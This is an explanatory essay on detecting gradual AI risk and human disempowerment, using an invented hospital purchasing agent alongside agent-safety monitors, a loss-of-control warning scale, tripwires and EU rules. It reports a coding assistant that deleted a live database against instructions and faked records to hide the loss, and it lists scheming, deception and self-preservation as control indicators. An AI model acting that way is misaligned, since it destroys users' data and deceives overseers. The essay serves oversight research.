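Most research on detecting gradual risk in AI agents looks for it within a single run. *ATBench* tests whether models can correctly label 1,000 complete runs as safe or unsafe. The runs average nine turns each, and 503 are safe and 497 unsafe. Language models wrote them from plans that specified the task, the tools, the risk and where it would appear. The researchers built safe and unsafe versions of the same scenario, and in some runs a risk planted early takes effect only several turns later. People then checked the whole set and corrected five of the safe or unsafe labels.

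GPT-5.4 had the best F1 score, at 76.7 percent. F1 combines the share of unsafe runs a system catches, which was 87.1 percent for GPT-5.4, with the share of its alarms that are right, which was 68.5 percent. GPT-5.4 identified the source of the risk in only a third of the unsafe runs. LlamaGuard3-8B, a model designed to screen conversations, caught 3.8 percent of the unsafe runs.

Half the runs in the benchmark are unsafe, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be in practice. Judging by its scores, GPT-5.4 flagged about 40 percent of the safe runs. If 1 percent of the purchasing agent's 5,000 monthly runs were unsafe and the error rates were the same, GPT-5.4 would catch about 44 of the 50 unsafe runs and raise nearly 2,000 false alarms.

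A monitor that reads only finished runs also can't prevent anything. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRACES*, estimate risk while the run is still going on. A small language model reads each step, and their system uses its internal activity rather than its written answer. They first train the system to recognise eight recurring patterns in that activity. One of them, for example, appears when a tool returns irrelevant web pages and the agent carries on regardless. A second network then follows how the patterns change from step to step and estimates

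q(t) = P(the whole run will turn out unsafe, given the steps up to t)

The system gives a warning when q(t) passes a threshold. Each training run is labelled safe or unsafe only as a whole, so Li and colleagues had to decide what the system should learn about individual steps. They trained it to give low scores throughout safe runs and scores that rise towards the end of unsafe ones. In one unsafe run, an agent looked up business contacts, then used account credentials, and finally set up a payment without asking. The risk score rose sharply at step 6 of 10, before the payment.

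On *ATBench*, the two versions of the system had F1 scores of 84.5 and 86.3 percent. The comparison with GPT-5.4 is rough because Li and colleagues trained their system on 60 percent of the runs and tested it on another 20 percent, while GPT-5.4 had no such training. Scores also depend on the set-up, since GPT-5.2 scored 72 percent in *ATBench*'s own test but 62 percent in Li and colleagues' test.

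The early warnings missed more unsafe runs. The two versions flagged 47.5 and 41.4 percent of unsafe runs before the last step, so even a warning at the second-to-last step counts as early. About 76 percent of the second version's early alerts were right. Li and colleagues also trained the system to treat every step of an unsafe run as unsafe. It then flagged 87 percent of unsafe runs early, but only 57 percent of its early alerts were right.

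Unfamiliar work is harder still. The system was 69 percent accurate when trained on *ATBench* and tested on another set of runs, compared with 82 percent for a system trained on that set. All of these runs were recordings, so the study doesn't show how much harm a warning would prevent in practice.

Companies have begun to monitor sequences of actions in real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company paused internal access to a long-running model after unwanted behaviour that its tests had not caught. OpenAI then added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect, and restored limited access. The company reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions when it replayed earlier situations, but gives no detection rate.

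A hospital group could get more out of such a monitor by keeping a cumulative sum of the average risk score of each week's runs. If the average rose slowly from 0.10 to 0.12, the sum could trigger a warning even if no single run did. This would reveal a change in how the agent behaves across many runs, but not that a glove maker had closed or a buyer had retired. Those events happen outside the runs, so the group still needs the quotes, stock counts and staff register.

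### Warning levels and tripwires

Governments use warning levels for terrorism and military readiness so that many people can respond to the same assessment. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report from the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a scale for AI systems that escape human control. It borrows a distinction from military intelligence between an indicator, which is something to watch for, and an indication, which is evidence that the thing is happening.

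The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training, and drift in a model's behaviour. The levels depend on where signs of these appear and how serious they are.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications in research, testing or use |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
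| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, or two indicators together in one system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

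The criteria are hard to apply consistently. In one of the report's cases, from 2025, a coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, and created more than 4,000 fake user records that hid the loss. As an isolated incident, this fits level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues link it to deception, self-preservation and scheming, and it involved concealment and harm, which are criteria for level 4. The wording doesn't make clear whether a case has to meet all the criteria for a level or only some, so two people could disagree about whether the same incident should raise the alarm.

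The scale doesn't assign a response to any level, either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave practical measures to later publications and take no position on the current level. They warn that by level 4, the systems may already be in wide use.

The larger problem for the hospital group is that all seven indicators concern what the AI does. The report says that people can lose control by gradually handing decisions over, but none of its indicators measures this, so the purchasing agent would have stayed at level 0 for all 18 months.

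A tripwire is a finding that triggers a response decided in advance. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, discusses commitments of the form "if a model has capability X, protections Y must be in place", with development or release delayed if necessary. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks of this kind at the time. Karnofsky proposes six tripwires, all dangerous abilities, such as guiding a non-expert through making a biological weapon.

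These tripwires concern what models can do, but parts of Karnofsky's reasoning also apply to what people can no longer do. He argues that tripwires are most useful when the response is expensive or needs long preparation, since people can take quick, cheap precautions without waiting. The hospital group could pay its second trainer to stay now, but rebuilding a team of buyers takes long enough to need a tripwire.

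He also suggests pairing each tripwire with the hardest test that is practical to run, then designing tests around it that take less effort to run. A dangerous model should be able to pass these smaller tests too, so failing them is reassuring. For the hospitals, the hardest test would be to withdraw the agent completely, and a smaller one would be to ask each buyer to place five orders by hand. In this case failure is a warning, because buyers who can't manage five orders won't manage a full day's work.

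### Graded responses

The group needs responses of different strengths, because few managers would withdraw the agent over one bad reading. It could agree on five, in rising order of disruption:

1. Investigate. The auditor has two weeks to find out whether the reading reflects a real change. More orders without a second quote might only mean a bad flu season.
2. Restore a human step. A buyer decides which orders are urgent enough to skip the quote, or the committee approves any removal from the supplier list.
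3. Require practice without AI. Each buyer places orders by hand one day a fortnight.
4. Reduce the agent's scope. It keeps buying gloves and dressings but no longer buys infusion sets or vets suppliers.
5. Withdraw the agent.

The response has to fit the problem. Practice helps buyers whose skills have faded, but it won't bring back a supplier that has closed. Restoring a human step takes effect quickly if the people who did it are still there. Otherwise, the group has to hire someone first.

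As the group comes to depend more on the agent, it becomes less able to withdraw it. By month 18, the remaining buyers could take over only about a tenth of the agent's work while the group rebuilt the team. The group should therefore check regularly that it can still carry out each response on the list, and raise the alarm if one is no longer possible.

Some limits can apply before a trend appears. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, military uses and critical infrastructure. The minimum would vary by area, depending on what it takes for decisions to be legitimate and reversible.

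The wording of such a rule matters. Suppose it requires at least two people in every group that can settle a decision. The committee of five managers would break the rule if AI agents held two of the five seats, because both agents and one manager would form a majority. A committee of five managers with an AI screener would comply, because every proposal would need three managers to pass. But no proposal could pass without the screener either. The group could close this gap by also requiring that people alone can settle any decision, for example by letting four managers overrule the screener.

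### Acting early or acting late

Suppose the cumulative sum for second quotes has just passed its threshold. The purchasing director can put a buyer in charge of those quotes for six months, which costs $30,000, or she can wait 26 weeks to see whether the problem is real. If the alarm is false, waiting costs nothing. If it is real, the smaller suppliers lose more business in the meantime, and winning them back will cost $160,000. Assuming that early action works, it is cheaper on average when

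p > cost of acting early / cost of acting late

where p is the probability that the problem is real. Here the ratio is 30,000/160,000, or 19 percent, so the director should act even if she thinks the alarm is probably false.

However, the group has to choose h before it knows p. A lower h detects real changes sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose a real shift of one standard deviation begins once every two years on average, each false alarm costs $30,000, and the cost of reversal rises by $5,000 a week. With an h of 4 standard deviations, false alarms cost about $4,700 a year and delays about $21,000, for a total of about $25,600. The total is $27,700 with an h of 5 and $29,200 with an h of 3, so 4 is the cheapest of the three.

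The table repeats the calculation for slower and faster increases in the cost of reversal.

| Rise in cost per week | Cost of acting 26 weeks late | Act now if p is above | Best whole number for h | Mean delay in detection | Time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $82,000 | 37% | 5 | 10 weeks | 18 years |
| $5,000 | $160,000 | 19% | 4 | 8 weeks | 6 years |
| $20,000 | $550,000 | 5% | 3 | 6 weeks | 2 years |

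As delaying reversal gets more expensive, the group should act on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms. All the costs are invented, and in practice their weekly rise would be the hardest to estimate. The group could start by asking suppliers how long they would keep an idle production line and what they would charge to restart it.

The harm from delay may also jump instead of rising steadily. Suppose a small supplier will scrap its machines after 20 weeks without enough orders, and the group needs 12 weeks to arrange a contract that would save them. With an h of 5, the alarm takes 10 weeks on average, so the contract would be ready in week 22, which is too late. With an h of 3, the alarm takes 6 weeks on average, and the contract would be ready in week 18. Because these delays are averages, the group would want a margin wider than two weeks.

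The threshold can be lower if the first response to an alarm is cheap. If the alarm only starts an investigation that costs $2,000 and reliably settles whether the change is real, the best h for the middle row of the table falls from 4 to 2. The group would then investigate a false alarm about every nine months, but it would detect a real change in a little over four weeks on average. In the ten-week example, the auditor would have started asking about second quotes in week 4.

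## Where do these checks fail or mislead?

When a reading crosses its threshold, the hospital group learns that it has lost suppliers, but not why. If the suppliers closed because wholesalers merged, restricting the agent won't bring them back. Finding the cause is hard for all five properties. An auditor also has to deal with missing records, misleading measures and the cost of the checks.

### Separating the system's effect from everything else

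Other things besides the agent changed in those 18 months. The finance director may have frozen hiring for reasons of her own, the price of latex may have risen, and buyers may have started using a public chatbot. If we simply compare the first month with the last, we wrongly attribute the effects of any such changes to the agent.

A staggered roll-out gives a fairer comparison. In an invented example, a health authority introduces the agent in 12 hospital groups, in an order drawn by lot. Four groups start immediately, four after six months and four after a year. Every group loses 4 suppliers to mergers each half-year, and groups using the agent lose another 6.

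| Average number of usable suppliers | Start | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First four groups, agent from the start | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Next four, agent from month 6 | 60 | 56 | 46 | 36 |
| Last four, agent from month 12 | 60 | 56 | 52 | 42 |

By month 12, the first groups have lost 20 suppliers, and the last groups, which don't have the agent yet, have lost 8. A year with the agent has therefore led to the loss of 12 suppliers. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

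After month 12, every group has the agent and loses 10 suppliers in the next half-year. An auditor who compared the last groups with the first over that period would find no difference and might conclude that the agent does no harm. The first groups are no longer a valid comparison, because the agent is still making them lose suppliers too.

Even the good comparison is imprecise with so few groups. If losses typically vary by 6 suppliers from one group to the next, the estimate of 12 has a margin of error of about 10 either way. The agent may also affect the waiting groups before they get it. They might stop replacing buyers because they know the agent is coming, or lose a glove maker that closed when the first groups stopped ordering. Drawing lots among regions that buy from different firms would reduce the risk of losing a supplier this way.

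People can also refuse to go without AI, as METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found when it repeated an experiment on programmers. In the first study, in early 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. The second study, which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. Developers from the first study now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits 4 percent less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect.

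METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks for the same reason, and one finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to take part.

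A withdrawal test that relied on volunteers would have the same flaw. The buyers who could least manage without the agent would stay away, and the office would look less dependent than it is. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, and tasks that the developers don't choose. The hospital authority could more simply take its measurements before the agent arrives and keep a few groups without it for as long as possible. Once every group has adopted the agent, the authority can still withdraw it from a few randomly chosen groups. That would show what they would lose now, but not how they would have fared if they had never had it.

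### Twenty fallback suppliers that are all one firm

Every hospital group can pass its own checks while the sector is in danger. Suppose 20 groups each use 10,000 infusion sets a week, and each has a fallback supplier. Each group's auditor asks the fallback for a firm quote for 10,000 sets within a week and gets one. But all 20 groups have chosen the same supplier, and it can spare only 30,000 sets a week. If three groups need it at the same time, it can supply them all. If five do, it can meet 60 percent of their needs, and if all 20 do, only 15 percent.

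The danger depends on whether the main suppliers fail together. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, more than three groups will need the fallback in the same month only 1.6 percent of the time. But if all the main suppliers get their tubing from one factory, which has the same 5 percent chance of closing, all 20 groups will need the fallback 5 percent of the time. In both cases, an average of one group a month needs the fallback, so no group could tell the two cases apart by looking at its own failure rate. But the sector's average shortfall is about 45 times as large in the second case.

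*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a March 2026 working draft by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes a similar problem in government. A million AI-written comments on a proposed rule can overwhelm the agency that has to read them, even if each comment is acceptable and would do no harm alone. The draft argues that the main regulatory frameworks, including the EU's AI Act and NIST's risk management framework, focus on individual harms and specific uses and offer only limited tools to assess such combined effects.

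To find the shared fallback, someone has to compare the 20 answers. A health ministry could ask each group once a year for the name of its fallback, the quantity it is counting on and the factories its main suppliers use. EU financial supervisors already do something similar with firms' registers of technology contracts. The ministry could then ask the fallback firm to quote for all 20 groups at once. The groups might not want to show each other their supplier lists, so the ministry could tell them only which firms had promised too much. The groups could then pay the fallback firm to hold more stock, or some could choose a different fallback.

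### Who can see what

The ministry would be asking for facts that the groups already have. For many other checks, no one organisation holds all the records.

| | Can usually see | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's developer | Conversations and runs, often from many customers | Empty shelves, departing buyers, closed suppliers |
| The hospital group | Its own staff, stock and suppliers | Other groups, changes inside the model |
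| A regulator | What the other two report or have to hand over | Most of the daily record |

For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders might detect that people are losing control of AI systems. They conclude that many of the most informative records, such as internal logs, are private, and that the cloud companies that can see some of them don't monitor AI for safety. Procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings are easier to get and moderately useful. For example, an outsider could learn from a public hospital group's budget that it had cut its purchasing posts from 14 to three. Bollinger and colleagues call their methods exploratory and have not validated them on real incidents.

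Privacy limits what even the developer should do with its records. Skumanich and Kim (2026), in *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution*, propose monitoring only aggregate patterns, such as sudden jumps in output or the same text structure turning up in unrelated work. They rule out following individuals from one session to the next. This protects users, but it makes dependence hard to measure. Suppose 20 of a firm's 100 employees can't do their work without a chatbot in January, and 20 can't in June. The aggregate figure is 20 percent both times, whether these are the same 20 people, who may be stuck, or 20 different people, in which case everyone in the January group has recovered.

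The firm could ask for volunteers, link their records under a code and publish only the number of January's 20 who were still struggling in June. But volunteers may not be typical, and a code would do little to protect the three buyers at the hospital group, because their colleagues could easily guess which records were whose.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to collect and share some of this information, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. The provider, the company that develops a system or markets it under its own name, must gather and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, this includes interactions with other AI systems where relevant, and some of the data may come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must monitor the system, keep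 its logs for at least six months and report risks, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

Most of this has yet to take effect. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start of the deployers' duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

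It is less clear when the providers' duty starts. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, gives 2 August 2026 for AI in several kinds of regulated product. But the monitoring is meant to check compliance with requirements that don't apply until the two later dates, so it may have little practical effect before then. The Commission also has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. The old wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* prints next to the new, required the Commission to issue a binding template by 2 February 2026.

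These rules probably wouldn't cover the purchasing agent. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists sensitive areas including critical infrastructure and access to essential public services, but buying catheters doesn't obviously belong to any of them. Even a system that the rules cover could pass while its users lost their skills, because the provider has to check requirements such as accuracy and human oversight, not what the staff could do without the system.

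Six months of logs may be enough to investigate an accident, but not a slow change. An auditor who arrived at the hospital group in month 18 might find nothing from before month 12, and so no record of the committee giving up the supplier list in month 10. The group could easily solve this by keeping monthly totals for each indicator for as long as the agent runs.

A regulator may also have only part of the evidence. The Digital Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office order companies to give it access to their AI systems and to retain records. But this power mainly covers AI on very large online platforms and companies that build both a model and the system that runs on it. A hospital group that only uses such a system stays under national supervision. So the AI Office could have the developer's records while a national authority has the hospitals' records, and they would have to combine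 the two.

### When a measure stops measuring

A figure can also become less reliable because people know that someone is watching it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Suppose the hospital group's chief operating officer loses her bonus if staff can place fewer than 125 orders a day by hand. The three buyers have 1,350 working minutes a day between them, and an average order takes 54 minutes, so they can place 25. But reordering the same gloves from the same firm takes only ten minutes. If she picks only orders like that for the test, the buyers can place 135 and pass.

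The auditor can prevent this by drawing the orders at random on the morning of the test. She can also track a second figure that doesn't affect anyone's pay. The software company that set out to double its merged pull requests would also have needed a second figure, since a developer can raise that count by splitting one change into two.

A measure can fail even when nobody is gaming it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues give the example of officials who judge how much citizens care about a proposed rule by how long and well-argued their comments are. Once people use AI to write their comments, a long, well-argued comment no longer reflects effort, even if it comes from a real person who means it. Similarly, an auditor who judged buyers by their written reasons for choosing a supplier would learn little once AI drafted the reasons, and would do better to ask the buyers in person.

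Approval records can also mislead. If a buyer must approve every supplier the agent drops, the log will show 100 percent human approval even if she never opens a file. IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals, says an organisation chart doesn't prove oversight. It would look for a named reviewer with the authority to decide, a rule for when to intervene, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. Bollinger and colleagues say operators review an agent's output less critically as the agent proves useful, so monitoring has to cover how people respond to the agent as well as what it does.

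One way to test whether a buyer's signature is an independent check on an agent is to have her record her own decision before she sees the agent's, in a random tenth of cases. Suppose she disagrees with the agent in 12 percent of those cases but overrules it in only 1 percent of the others. Then in about 11 of every 100 ordinary cases, she is apparently approving a decision she would have made differently. The agent may be right in some of those cases, but her signature isn't an independent check.

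User satisfaction can mislead too, since Claude's users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them. The developers METR studied were also keen on AI, and one compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That could mean AI helps them a great deal, they have lost the habit of working without it, or both. Their own estimates of how much time AI saves can't show which, because METR has found such estimates quite unreliable. An auditor would need to time the same people on similar tasks over several months, and ask what they can do without AI rather than whether they like it.

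### What the checks cost

These checks take time from people who may have little to spare. Suppose that every month the hospital group spends 10 hours on suppliers' quotes, 5 on planted errors, 8 on stock counts and 10 on investigating alarms. A ten-day withdrawal test every quarter, with all three buyers, adds an average of 75 hours a month, bringing the total to 108 hours, or about 23 percent of the buyers' working time. The buyers would place some orders during the test, so not all of that time is lost, but the group might still prefer to run the full test once a year and use the quicker counts in between.

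False alarms can make a monitor do more harm than good. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which meant that someone already suspected an infection.

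The purchasing group could make the same mistake if it built a shortage alarm from past records and included emergency courier orders. Buyers call a courier only once they know something is running out, so the alarm would do very well on old data but give no warning. The group should test each alarm using only what it would have known at the time.

The auditor can become a bottleneck herself. If no supplier can join the list without her approval and she is ill for three weeks, the hospitals can't buy from anyone new until she returns. A deputy with the same authority would solve this. A second AI system could take over much of the checking, but the group would then depend on that system too, and someone would still need to be able to run the checks without it.

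### Is this monitoring needed at all?

Whether these checks are worth the effort depends partly on how fast AI spreads and how well institutions adapt. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, as those of electricity did. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factories first had to reorganise around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations will want to see a system perform reliably in less important work first. They think people will stay in control and that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI.

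In "Gradual Disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to wear such safeguards down. A hospital group that keeps all 14 buyers pays 11 more salaries than its rival, and as long as nothing goes wrong, it just looks inefficient. The purchasing agent also shows the limits of trust earned step by step. The committee gave it the supplier list because it had done so well with the paperwork.

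The two camps disagree more about how to act on the results of monitoring than about monitoring itself. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to monitor how people use AI and where it fails, require reports of harmful incidents and develop early-warning systems. They regard concentration of power and the erosion of social trust as serious risks, though unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. But they oppose drastic restrictions on AI, partly because they think nobody can give a well-founded probability for a catastrophe without precedents or a precise model.

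That objection also limits where the hospital group's rule for acting on an alarm can be used, because the rule requires a probability. After a few dozen alarms, the group will have a fair idea of how often they are real, but nobody has a similar record of societies losing their influence to AI.

Some observations would help to decide between the two views.

| What to watch | Would favour Narayanan and Kapoor | Would favour Kulveit and colleagues |
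|---|---|---|
| Organisations that fail a withdrawal test | They retrain or rehire people | They stop running the test |
| Organisations that keep staff in practice | They hold their own against rivals | They lose business to cheaper rivals |
| AI in high-stakes work | It spreads slowly, after testing | It spreads as fast as elsewhere |
| Safeguards that follow an accident | They last | They weaken under competition |
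| People who supervise AI | They catch and correct its mistakes | They approve almost everything |

Rising use of AI would not settle the question, since both sides expect it. METR's trouble with recruitment shows that programmers' working habits can change within about a year. But programmers can often undo a mistake easily, and both sides might expect them to adopt AI early.

The delay to the EU's rules can also be read both ways. The European Parliament and Council attribute it to late technical standards and a heavier burden on companies than expected. Narayanan and Kapoor, who take worries about excessive regulation of high-risk AI seriously, could see it as a sensible correction, while Kulveit and colleagues could see it as a safeguard weakening. The delay should be easier to judge once the rules either take effect on the new dates or are delayed again.

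The gradual-disempowerment argument also has a problem with its baseline. Kulveit and colleagues assume that today's economies and states serve people fairly well, though they don't claim these systems are just. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who share much of their concern, stress that institutions were unequal before AI and have long favoured organised and well-funded groups. They cite Gilens and Page (2014), who examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that the majority of citizens generally lost when they disagreed with economic elites or organised interests.

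If most people had little influence before AI, they have less to lose to it, and restoring the old arrangement would be a poor remedy. But the danger could also be greater than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, because institutions that already fail to correct known problems may be slow to notice new ones.

The hospital group could have a similar problem with its baseline. Suppose the number of buyers had already fallen from 20 to 14 in the five years before the agent arrived. At that rate, the group would have lost about two more in the next 18 months even without the agent, so the agent would account for roughly nine of the 11 departures. The group would also have to ask whether 14 buyers were enough to begin with.
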